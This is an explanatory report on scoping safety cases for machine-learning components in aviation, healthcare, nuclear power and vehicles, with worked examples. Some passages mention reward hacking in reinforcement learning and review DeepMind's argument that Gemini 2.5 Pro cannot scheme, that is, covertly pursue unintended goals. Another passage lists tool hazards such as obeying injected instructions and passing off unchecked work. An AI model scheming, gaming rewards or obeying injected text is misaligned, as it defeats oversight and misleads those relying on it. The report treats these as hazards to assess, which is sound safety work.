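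### AMLAS in the NHS

British health services also have guidance written for AMLAS. A University of York project found that AMLAS closely matched how makers of healthcare products already worked but needed more detail on some points. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, adds that detail.

NHS Digital wants manufacturers to state the intended use and its limitations twice, for the component during scoping and again for the finished model. This should prevent a hospital from gradually extending a tool to patients or decisions that nobody assessed. NHS Digital also wants clinicians to take part before the first stage of AMLAS begins, because engineers and safety specialists alone are unlikely to identify all the hazards correctly. For example, a clinician may know that a ward acts on a scan before the formal report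 arrives.

NHS Digital suggests finding the hazards with techniques that use guidewords such as "incorrect", "omission" and "late". For each flow of information in the patient's care, a team asks what would happen if it went wrong in each of these ways. The team also writes requirements for the people involved, covering problems such as automation bias.

The guidance sets no required accuracy. Manufacturers choose the metrics and justify them for the clinical use, including the balance between sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves alone). Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and ten of them have cancer:

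| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 95% | 1 | About 50 |
| Second | 70% | 99% | 3 | About 10 |

Which model is safer depends on what the hospital does with the result, so the manufacturer needs to know that before it sets a target. The first model is probably safer if a false alarm leads to another harmless scan, but the second may be safer if a false alarm leads straight to risky surgery.

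A model with very high sensitivity can still be dangerous. If one cancer in 100 is of a rare type, a model can miss every case of that type and still find 99% of cancers. NHS Digital warns that a high score is little evidence of how well a model detects rare conditions when the data contains too few cases of them.

Some requirements have no obvious numerical measure. NHS Digital calls properties such as trust "soft constraints", and suggests adding them to the performance and robustness requirements in AMLAS. It acknowledges that people define these properties differently, so manufacturers have to decide what a term means, and for which users, before they can test it. For example, it is much easier to check whether a doctor can see which part of the scan led to the result than whether doctors trust the model.

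International guidance for medical devices is also close to publication. A technical specification on machine learning was approved for publication in June 2026, according to a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO TS 24971-2 ED1*, 2026). The specification explains how to apply ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks.

### Nuclear power

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no equivalent of EASA's detailed objectives for machine learning, but it has commissioned research on what it might need. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, recommends examining the whole "AI-modulated system" before analysing the hazards of the AI component. That system includes its operators and the equipment that can step in when the AI is wrong.

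Adelard starts with the system because it doubts that anyone can fully justify the component. British nuclear policy calls for two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system. The first is "production excellence", which shows that the developers followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system. The second is independent checks of whether the system is fit for purpose.

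Machine learning makes both good development practice and independent testing less effective as sources of assurance. Good practice for training models changes quickly, and it removes faults less reliably than good practice for ordinary software does. Independent testers have to treat the trained model largely as a black box. Fixing one fault can also introduce others. If a team retrains a model because it misreads one type of gauge, the new model may misread gauges that the old one read correctly, so the team has to repeat all its tests.

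Adelard concludes that for many AI components, no amount of testing is likely to give as much confidence as engineers expect from conventional software. It therefore proposes concentrating on uses where the surrounding system can accept or make up for the AI's mistakes. Before development, a nuclear operator would then have to show what happens when the component is wrong, as well as how often it will be right.

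Developers can limit the harm by making the component favour the safer error. Adelard gives the example of face recognition at a controlled entrance, which developers can tune to refuse people when it is unsure. This helps keep intruders out, but in a fire it could delay the emergency crew, so engineers have to define the safe outcome for each situation.

Adelard also warns against using a person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of noticing. EASA likewise says that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

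### Where the sectors agree and differ

All these texts start from the surrounding system or its use, but they have very different legal force:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What to settle first | Who judges the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects | Users, tasks, system boundaries and operating conditions | EASA or another aviation authority |
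| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Hazards and requirements of the system | Aviation authorities |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Vehicle context, input space and allocated requirements | Government authorities in Europe; the manufacturer itself in the United States |
| NHS Digital's supplement | Guidance | Intended use, limitations and clinical hazards | Device regulators and the bodies they approve, if the product is a medical device |
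| Adelard's report | Research for a regulator | The whole system and its ability to tolerate errors | The ONR |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties that take effect in phases | Intended purpose | Depends on the sector |

The texts seem to disagree most sharply about the value of performance scores, but their positions are closer than they look. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", whereas NHS Digital warns that high performance is not the same as safe performance. However, the two aviation bodies also require a hazard assessment and requirements on the whole system. If engineers derive the thresholds from these, meeting the thresholds is good evidence of safety.

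EASA and Adelard disagree more seriously about what test results can prove. EASA expects applicants to derive conservative failure probabilities from them where the safety assessment requires numbers. Adelard agrees that treating a model's failures as random is practical, but argues that engineers lack the techniques to model them accurately. EASA's limit on the most critical uses partly addresses this problem, because a poor estimate does less harm where a failure would have milder consequences.

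*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks verifiable risk thresholds, and cites aviation's software standard, DO-178, as proof that such thresholds are possible. The criticism of AI regulation is fair, but DO-178 is a weak example because, as Pai notes, aviation's software guidelines avoid failure probabilities. A verified failure rate for a neural network would therefore be new in aviation too.

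One advantage in aviation is that the regulator sets the limit for the system as a whole. Two companies whose systems could cause the same "minor" failure condition must meet the same limit on its probability. They can dispute whether the condition is minor, but not the limit for minor conditions. Each company then chooses its own metrics and divides the limit among the parts of its system.

In Hawkins's example for cars, the developers' own analysis also has to produce the top-level figure, the permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. One company might allow one miss every 1,000 miles and another one every 100,000. Over 10 million miles, the first company's cars could miss 10,000 stop signs and the second's 100. Both companies could have complete documents in which every requirement traces back to the one above it, so a reviewer has to ask how each company justified its top-level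 figure.

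## Can learning agents and general-purpose models be scoped in the same way?

Engineers can set a limit on missed stop signs because the detector has one task, people can label every image correctly, and the engineers know which car will use it. AMLAS depends on all three conditions, since it focuses on models that finish supervised training before deployment. Paterson and colleagues leave other kinds of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, to future work.

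Each condition can fail. An agent that steers a vehicle affects what its sensors detect next, so its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. A system that recommends drug doses can't be checked against known correct answers, because nobody knows how the same patient would have fared on a different dose. A large language model, trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, may draft letters in one company and summarise alarms in another.

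Models that keep learning in service are harder still, because engineers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases.

### When actions change the environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time.

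*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning agents under the name AMLAS-RL. The scoping stage stays the same. The differences begin in the second stage, where the requirements have to cover whole sequences of actions, because engineers can't tell whether a single left turn is safe without knowing where the vehicle goes next. The agent's requirements also overlap with the system's. If the agent controls the entire vehicle, the two may be identical. If it only steers, engineers still have to divide the requirements between the agent and whatever controls the speed.

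Scoping an agent seems to take more work than AMLAS-RL suggests. A detector's failure probability depends on where the car drives, but an agent's also depends on its policy. If retraining makes a delivery robot keep close to walls, it will meet opening doors far more often, even in the same building. The description of the environment has to cover how the surroundings respond to the agent, including in places that only an unusual policy would reach.

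AMLAS-RL replaces the fixed datasets of AMLAS with plans for training, testing and verification. Agents usually train in a simulator, which in effect supplies the data, so the simulator has to reproduce the operating environment accurately and cover enough of it.

### A simulated delivery vehicle

The paper's worked example is a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Around it are eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods, and one obstacle, all in random positions. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. It has three safety requirements, here slightly reworded:

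1. It must reach the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. It must not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps.
3. Its probability of hitting the obstacle on a mission must be no more than 0.1.

The second requirement comes from a hazard analysis, which found that about 20 timesteps in total could put the goods at substantial risk. The third protects the staff who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle. But the paper doesn't explain why one collision in ten missions is acceptable, a rate that would allow a vehicle making 20 deliveries a day to hit something twice a day.

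Because the agent controls the whole vehicle, the team passes these requirements to the developers unchanged. The developers then write a reward for each timestep:

reward = β × (reduction in distance to the destination) − penalty

Here β scales the reward for progress. The penalty is 0.1 for a timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. (The printed formula gives the penalties a minus sign, so subtracting them would reward collisions. The results suggest that this is a misprint.)

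This reward is a poor substitute for the requirements. It penalizes the 21st timestep in an unsafe zone the same as the first, although the limit is 20. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone, and the paper doesn't trace that ratio to the hazard analysis. There is no bonus for arriving, so a vehicle that stops just short of its destination receives almost the full reward for progress but fails the first requirement.

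The agent also lacks information it needs about how much energy it has left and how long it has already spent in unsafe zones, because its 48 inputs are all readings from range sensors. Comparing the inputs with the requirements during scoping could have revealed this before training.

The developers tested the trained vehicle, and a separate team then verified it:

| Measure | Limit | Developers' test (1,000 missions) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
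|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

For the last column, the verification team ran 5,000 more missions to estimate how often the vehicle moves between simplified states, then calculated the outcomes with a program called PRISM. The printed formulas for this step swap the symbols for arriving and colliding, so, as written, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The percentages suggest the team calculated the right quantities, but the same mistake in the actual files could have led it to approve a dangerous vehicle.

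The paper concludes that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and advises the team to return to the third stage of AMLAS-RL. The apparent passes are only weak evidence that the vehicle meets the requirements. If four missions in five avoid the unsafe zones and the fifth spends 80 timesteps in them, the average is only 16 timesteps per mission. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score 60.2% or better in about one in twelve 1,000-mission tests.

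In about 32% of the developers' test missions, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided, so it must have run out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 units of energy on average, which suggests that the vehicles that ran out were stuck or circling. The trial ends when the energy runs out, so if a vehicle is stranded in an unsafe zone, any further time its goods spend there is not counted.

An agent can also earn a high reward through unwanted behaviour, which is known as reward hacking. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might endanger its load. The team could then add a requirement, or a "shield" that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. The researchers plan to repeat the case with a physical robot.

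A more realistic test of scoping for reinforcement learning is the sepsis-treatment system whose developers found the first two stages of AMLAS difficult. The system uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers could not have learned from any reward formula how a recommendation might contribute to unsafe treatment.

### Models trained before anyone chose a use

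The company that trains a general-purpose model may not know the task, the users or the role of the output, so it can't state an intended use. It can forbid some uses, but it can't analyse the hazards of a power station when it doesn't know the model will be used there. The same false statement that a valve is closed may be deadly in a control room but harmless in a language lesson.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a general-purpose model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. Developers also often lack a stable set of right answers, so they compare the system with the people or software it replaces. If nobody certified that baseline, "no worse than before" is a weak claim. If another company hosts the model, that company may update it without notice, so the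 version in use may differ from the one the integrator tested.

Open-ended instructions cause a further problem. *ARGOS* (2026), a method for finding the hazards of robots that take commands in ordinary language, criticises existing tools for starting from a fixed list of functions such as "lift". Putting a kettle on a shelf is harmless if the kettle is empty, but not if it is full of boiling water and a child is standing below. ARGOS therefore identifies hazards from combinations of attributes instead of the name of the function.

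The engineers who build a model into a product can still fix a great deal. Adelard mentions language models that summarise plant data for nuclear operators. For a similar assistant that searches maintenance records, the scope might look like this:

| | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise past faults on a named pump | Advise whether the pump is safe to run |
| Users | Maintenance planners | Control-room operators |
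| Inputs | Questions and approved records | Emails, web pages and live sensor data |
| Outputs | A summary with record numbers | Commands to equipment |
| Tools | Read-only search | Anything that can change a record or send a message |
| Version | One tested model with fixed settings | Untested updates |

These limits differ in strength. An instruction not to advise on running the pump is like a warning in a manual, because the model may not follow it. But if the assistant has no connection to the pump, no mistake in its text can start the pump directly. Ordinary software can check that every record number exists, but not whether the summary leaves out something important.

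*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists hazards of a safety-analysis tool built on language models. The tool might treat untrusted input as an instruction, invent a safety standard, export an unchecked analysis as if it had passed, or vary from run to run without disclosing it. Engineers can analyse all these hazards without knowing the model's internal workings. But the tool generated the list itself, so people still need to check for omissions. In the maintenance example, even an approved record could contain text that the model treats as an instruction, so the scope should also specify who may write the records.

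### Two research cases

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model and past incident reports to suggest hazard scenarios. Its scope is narrow because the model makes no decisions, and experts review, classify and accept every scenario before it enters any document relevant to certification. This review should catch nonsensical scenarios, but it can't catch hazards the tool never suggested, so analysts also need to search for hazards themselves.

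The language model is much closer to the controls in SimLingo, a driving system that combines vision, language and action. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies the car industry's usual hazard analysis to SimLingo. The researchers state their assumptions, list the system's functions, work out how each could fail, rate the resulting hazards and set safety goals for the most important ones.

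The usual analysis is easier to apply here than to a household robot because a car can only do such things as steer, brake and accelerate, whatever the passenger says. But one assumption is that SimLingo is in "action mode", so the car also needs something to ensure that this is true whenever the argument relies on it.

### Scoping the application

Safety engineers call bought-in software without adequate development records "software of unknown pedigree". They can't use its development process as evidence that it is safe, so they limit the harm it can do and test it in its new role. They can treat a general-purpose model in much the same way.

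This approach fits Adelard's and EASA's advice to start with the system. EASA may exempt tools from qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs, and this exemption could also cover a tool built on a language model.

European regulators are gradually extending aviation rules to such models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first rule proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. EASA's proposed third concept paper already adds guidance on reinforcement learning. According to mefby's blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft also allows off-the-shelf language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be.

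Scoping a model this way works best when the model has few tools. A bought-in library that converts units can return a wrong number, but an agent that can run any command on a company's computers could do things that nobody thought to include in the hazard analysis.

### Arguing from the model's capabilities

Another approach asks what the model could do at worst. If it is incapable of causing a certain harm, its intended use matters much less. Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

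1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clarity of the argument but finds its scope incomplete. DeepMind did not say whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

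The reviewers also dispute the first step. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' threshold, but the losses from the CrowdStrike update met it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If one careless change can do that much damage, a model with the same access might need to deceive people only once.

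An inability argument also holds only for a limited time, because developers are trying to improve some of the capabilities whose absence it relies on. The reviewers therefore want the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so unpublished documents may fill some of the gaps, and they could not tell whether the case had informed a real decision.

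For a component in a safety-related system, this approach is at most a supplement. A model incapable of scheming can still summarise a pump's faults incorrectly, and the reviewers warn that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm. The argument is more useful when a model has broad access and nobody can list everything it might do.

### Keeping language models out of safety decisions

The strictest position is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, most of them foreign. Operational technology controls physical processes in places such as dams and wastewater plants. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because the models may be too unreliable and can fabricate plausible answers.

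They expect predictive models to work close to the equipment and language models to work mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant. They recommend pushing that data out so that the AI system needs no lasting access to the control network. They also want operators to be able to switch off AI features in equipment they buy.

The exclusion is a sensible default where an error could cause harm before anyone could correct it. But it is hard to say where a safety decision begins. If a language model omits a fault from a summary and a planner therefore postpones a repair, the planner made the decision, but the model contributed to the hazard. CISA recognises the danger of giving decision-makers false information, so a team following the guidance still has to trace where each output goes. The judgement about reliability may also change as models improve, though a better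 model would still need evidence for its particular role.

### What carries over and what is missing

The analysis of the whole system is the same for learning agents and general-purpose models. Engineers can still identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and allocate requirements without specifying a technology. They can also describe the users and connections as they would for any other component.

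Much of what follows lacks a tested method. AMLAS-RL shows how to organise the work for an agent, but not how to derive a reward from a safety requirement. For general-purpose models, there is no established way to list every hazard of open-ended instructions or to show that a dangerous capability is absent. It is also unclear how much earlier evidence remains valid after a provider updates the model.

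Repeating the tests after each update would take a lot of expert time. Suppose the maintenance assistant is allowed to omit a serious fault from no more than one summary in 10,000. By the formula Patel and Jung use, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent summaries without any such omission. If an expert needed one minute to check each summary, every update would require about 500 hours of checking.

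## Which questions must be answered and recorded before model development begins?

If a team builds its maintenance assistant before learning that checking will take 500 hours, it will be tempted to check less. It could have estimated the time at the start by deciding how many omissions were tolerable and who would look for them. Answering the twelve questions below lets a team make such decisions before development begins.

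AMLAS gives each scoping document a letter: A for the system safety requirements, B for the environment, C for the system, D for the component, E for the allocated requirements and G for the scoping argument. AMLAS doesn't specify who should answer each question or when to stop, so the entries in those two columns are suggestions.

| | Question | Who answers | Where the answer goes | Stop development if |
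|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system for, who acts on its output, and which uses are excluded? | The product's owner and its users | C | Nobody knows who will act on the output |
| 2 | Where and when will the system operate? | System engineers and people who know the site | B | A condition known to occur there is neither included nor excluded |
| 3 | What are the hazards of the whole system? | Safety engineers and operating staff | Hazard analysis, which supports A | Nobody has analysed the whole system |
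| 4 | How much risk is acceptable, and why? | The executive who answers for the risk, with any regulator | A | A limit has no number or no reason |
| 5 | What does each part of the system, including people, do about each hazard? | System architects | C | The design relies on a safeguard that nobody has agreed to provide |
| 6 | What is inside the component, what goes in and out, and how fast must it answer? | System architects and the lead ML developer | D | The sensor or the time limit is undecided |
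| 7 | In which conditions must the component work, and what takes over in the others? | Safety engineers and ML developers | B and D | Nothing covers one of the system's conditions |
| 8 | How could each kind of wrong output contribute to a hazard? | Safety engineers and ML developers | Hazard analysis | Nobody has traced the effects of a known kind of error |
| 9 | What is the component's share of each requirement, and who has the rest? | Safety engineers | E | The shares together exceed the system's limit |
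| 10 | How will testers know whether the component meets its share? | Independent testers and ML developers | E and a test plan | Testers can't establish the right answers or collect enough data |
| 11 | What do these answers assume, and who will check? | Safety engineers and an outside reviewer | G | Nobody is responsible for checking an important assumption |
| 12 | Which changes would reopen the answers? | Whoever approves changes to the system | Change plan | Nobody has the authority to halt a release |

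The first five questions concern the whole system. A team that starts with the sixth may look only for hazards its own component can cause and overlook a safeguard elsewhere that doesn't work. The order isn't strict, though, because the architects have to return to question 5 if they find that the component can't achieve its share.

Stopping development means that the team doesn't collect the main training data or choose a model for release. It can still experiment. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report that building a prototype of a pedestrian emergency-braking system before their hazard analysis sped up the later safety work.

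Several questions need both safety engineers and ML developers to answer them. Paterson and colleagues want the two groups to settle the descriptions together, because either group alone may make assumptions that invalidate the safety case. One named person should still sign each answer so that a later team knows whom to ask.

### A satellite service that detects wildfires

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to the ACTIONS satellite service. In the planned service, eight small satellites photograph the ground in several wavelengths as they pass over Oregon. A neural network on board marks the pixels that show fire. The satellite then sends a text alert with the time and location to a ground station, which passes it to the fire service.

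The network runs on the satellite because the radio link is slow. In an eight-minute pass over the ground station, the satellite can send about 30 full images, but it can send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds.

The paper answers most of the twelve questions at least in part:

| | Published answer | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn the fire service of active wildfires. Commercial uses, such as mapping burnt land, are outside the safety case | Which fire crews the team consulted, if any |
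| 2 | Oregon, in all four seasons | What covers the region at night |
| 3 | The emergency services miss a fire, or go to a false one | The hazard analysis itself |
| 4 | Match the US space agency's existing alert service, FIRMS, on missed fires and false alerts | The reasons for the limits on location and time |
| 5 | Satellites, radio links, ground station and fire service all contribute | What each part must achieve |
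| 6 | The network takes one image every five seconds and outputs a map of burning pixels | A time limit for each result |
| 7 | Forest, farmland, grassland, towns and industrial land, with any amount of cloud. Desert, sea, night, weak fires and fires under 30 by 30 metres are excluded | What detects the excluded fires |
| 8 | Missed, misplaced and false fires can delay crews or send them to the wrong place | How likely and how severe each outcome is |
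| 9 | The component has part of three requirements and none of the fourth | The other parts' shares |
| 10 | Compare the network's output with labelled satellite images | How many images the service takes in a month |
| 11 | The system safety requirements are correct | The evidence for this |
| 12 | Ground checks during operation may lead to software updates | Which findings would reopen the scope |

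Hawkins and colleagues deliberately exclude the system's safety assessment and overall safety case from their paper, so some of the missing answers may be in other documents. A company developing the service would need those answers before training the network.

### Why the component has no share of the three-hour limit

The service has four system safety requirements:

1. It must locate an active wildfire to within 200 metres.
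2. It must inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
3. It must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures.
4. It must raise no more false alerts than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month.

The first, third and fourth depend on what the network marks in an image, so the engineers allocated part of each to the component. The wording would suit any other fire detector equally well.

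The second depends mainly on how soon a satellite passes over the fire and how quickly the alert reaches the ground. The satellites that supply FIRMS pass over the same place every 14 hours to two days, and FIRMS then takes three hours to report, so a fire can burn for 51 hours before anyone receives an alert. A network that handles an image every five seconds uses less than a thousandth of those three hours, so halving its processing time would save almost nothing compared with the many hours that adding satellites could save.

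The decision is reasonable, but the component can still affect the delay. If it misses a fire on one pass, the alert has to wait for another satellite. If it takes too long, the satellite may lose contact with the ground station before the alert is ready. The component therefore needs its own time limit, even if that limit is a small part of the three hours.

The exclusions matter more. The three hours begin when the fire starts, but the component need not detect a fire until it measures 30 metres by 30 metres. It also need not work at night. Its scope begins at 7 a.m. each day, so a fire that starts at 7 p.m. could burn for 12 hours before the component is required to detect it.

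The satellites seem to be an even bigger obstacle. Each moves over the ground at 7.14 kilometres a second and photographs a strip at most 32.5 kilometres wide, so it can cover about 20 million square kilometres a day. Together, the eight would need just over three days to cover an area equal to the Earth's surface, about half of it in darkness. They can aim at chosen targets, but photographing one valley more often leaves less time for others. By this rough calculation, the satellites would take days to get a first photograph of most fires in Oregon.

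Hawkins and colleagues don't give the time between passes. Even a perfect network could not fix this problem, and someone reviewing only the component's safety case would not have to consider it.

### Gaps in the other three requirements

The developers turned the 200-metre limit into a rule that the network must not mark a pixel as fire if it is six or more pixels outside the real fire. Six pixels represent 180 metres, which leaves only 20 metres for errors in the rest of the system. At an altitude of 450 kilometres, an error of 0.0025 degrees in the satellite's estimate of where the camera is pointing would use up those 20 metres, and an error of 0.1 degrees would move the reported fire by nearly 800 metres. The service could correct for this by matching each image to a map, but somebody has to be responsible for doing so.

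The 95% requirement covers only fires that the instrument captures. A satellite takes one image every five seconds and travels 35.7 kilometres between images, but each image is at most 32.5 kilometres long. If these figures are right, successive images leave gaps of at least 3.2 kilometres, and a fire in a gap doesn't count as missed.

The component's target is narrower still, because it covers only fires above a certain intensity. Suppose one captured fire in ten is too small or too weak for the component's scope. The component could find 95% of the rest and meet its target, but the service would find only 85.5% of all captured fires.

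The limit on false alerts, by contrast, is much too generous. FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, of which about 52 are false. Hawkins and colleagues use that national figure as the limit for Oregon alone. If one in twenty of those fires were in Oregon, matching FIRMS would mean two or three false alerts a month there. At 52, crews might ignore the alerts or switch the system off, a danger that Hawkins and colleagues identify.

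The limit was also hard to test. The team planned to check the complete system against FIRMS, but the FIRMS satellites had photographed the fires at a different time, so people had to judge the results by eye. They counted no false detections by generous standards, 27 by moderate ones and 96 by the strictest. The strictest count is nearly twice the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues say it "marginally" missed. The count also comes from simulated satellite passes, so comparing it with a monthly limit requires knowing how many passes there are in a month.

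### How the answers enter the safety case

AMLAS presents its safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, in which arrows connect boxes for claims, context, assumptions and evidence. The team fills in the blanks in a template with its own documents.

The top claim in the scoping argument is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Four items of context tell the reader exactly what this means. For the wildfire detector they would be:

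- **Environment (B):** Oregon by day, with the land types, cloud and fires in the table above
- **System (C):** eight satellites, their cameras and radio links, the ground station and the fire service
- **Component (D):** the network on the satellite's computer, with its inputs and outputs
- **Allocated requirements (E):** the component's share of the limits on location, missed fires and false alerts

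Each item should refer to a particular version of a document. Paterson and colleagues give the example of "System and architecture report 2.04". If the architects issue version 2.05, the claim still refers to the old design until somebody checks whether the change matters.

They also recommend justifying separately that each document is good enough, but leave these justifications out of the diagram to keep it readable. A team that fills in the template mechanically could therefore name four documents without showing that any of them is complete.

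Below the top claim, the argument has two parts, development and deployment. The development part covers the work from setting the model's requirements to verifying the model. The deployment part has to show that the component still meets its requirements inside the real system.

Hawkins and colleagues published their case before the wildfire detector had flown, so their only evidence for deployment came from tests that connected it to simulated satellite hardware and used real images of Oregon.

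### The assumption behind the top claim

Box A1.1, beside the top claim, contains the assumption that the allocated requirements are correct. The rest of the component's argument relies on this assumption but includes no evidence for it.

Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that the allocated requirements are right and 99% confident that the component meets them. Their confidence that both are true can't be higher than 90%, even if further testing raises the second figure to 99.9%. The team would do better to spend its time on the hazard analysis than on testing more images.

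The false-alert limit shows how this can happen. If the limit of 52 a month is too high for Oregon, a network that raises 50 false alerts still meets its requirement and the component's argument is still valid, but the fire crews have an unsafe service.

Putting the assumption in its own box is better than hiding it, and it lets the component's developers work without repeating the analysis of the whole system. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for it to the overall system's safety case. For the wildfire service, the most useful items would be:

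- the hazard analysis, with the method and the people who took part, including fire crews and dispatchers
- a calculation showing that the shares of the satellite, component, radio link and ground station together meet each of the four limits
- the reason for each limit, such as data on how much a fire spreads in three hours
- a review by people who did not write the requirements
- a trial of the whole service, from the start of a controlled fire to the arrival of the alert

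The calculation would probably have revealed the satellite coverage problem before anyone trained a network. A trial gives stronger evidence because it can also expose delays that nobody thought to include, but it comes much later. The team therefore has to begin development with a provisional assumption and record when the missing evidence is due.

### SMIRK: a complete set of documents

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the one that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK, their braking system, is useful. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When a radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network and a set of simple rules, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, reject detections that look unlike the training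 data or are physically implausible. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

AMLAS calls for 34 items, and Borg and colleagues list where to find each one. The items include the scoping documents, the trained model, the test results, a log of known errors and 185 gigabytes of images and labels. Anyone can download the software and repeat the tests.

SMIRK's declared scope is narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, between open green fields. The sun is overhead, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain or other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

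Borg and colleagues chose these conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case, which was still large. A car for ordinary streets would need far more evidence, especially about objects it might mistake for people. SMIRK's tests used only five such objects, all simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

The set of documents is complete, but some of the answers are weak. The section on allocated requirements describes two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, but gives no limit on how often either may happen. The first numerical limits appear later, in the requirements on the model. Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy target from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from an acceptable level of risk, then checked it in a feasibility study and system tests.

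The system tests also show why the assumption about requirements matters. In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image and began to brake every time, but the car still hit two of the pedestrians. One started 15 metres from the car, which slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the collision. The other started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit that pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Better recognition would not have prevented either collision. SMIRK's system safety requirement is only that it start braking when a collision is imminent, so it met the requirement in both cases.

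The public documents also don't show who gave each answer. The industrial partners feared legal liability, so the project removed most of the attributions. It could not have published otherwise, but a company's internal record should keep the names.

### When to reopen the scope

Retraining alone rarely reopens the scope, but these findings should:

| Finding | Example from the wildfire service | Answers to revisit |
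|---|---|---|
| New failure mode | The network reports many false fires in towns | Hazards, conditions and safeguards |
| Changed sensor | A new camera has larger pixels | Component description and allocated requirements |
| Changed site | The service moves to a region with deserts | Environment, hazards and conditions |
| New user group | Residents receive alerts directly | Purpose, hazards and acceptable false alerts |
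| Requirement not met | False alerts exceed the limit | Acceptable risk and the division between parts |

The first of these really happened. Towns were within the declared scope, but the network failed on every urban image that an independent team tested it on. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should record towns as a limitation of use.

That makes the component's claim accurate, but the 95% requirement still applies to the whole region, and fires near towns threaten the most people. Someone has to decide whether the fire service should ignore satellite alerts from towns, check each one, or rely on other sources there. Each choice changes the hazards, so the safety engineers have to repeat part of their analysis. Hawkins and colleagues don't report whether anyone did this.

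Changing the camera can make an unchanged network violate a requirement. Six pixels cover 180 metres if each pixel covers 30 metres, but 300 metres if each covers 50. A network that passed its test with 30-metre pixels could therefore exceed the 200-metre limit with 50-metre pixels.

Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. They suggest using SMIRK to study how to widen declared conditions and update a safety case as the system changes.

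New users may need different limits on false alerts even if the alerts stay the same. A dispatcher can compare a false alert with other reports, but a family that receives it at home may drive onto a dangerous road. A limit that suited professional crews could be far too high for families.

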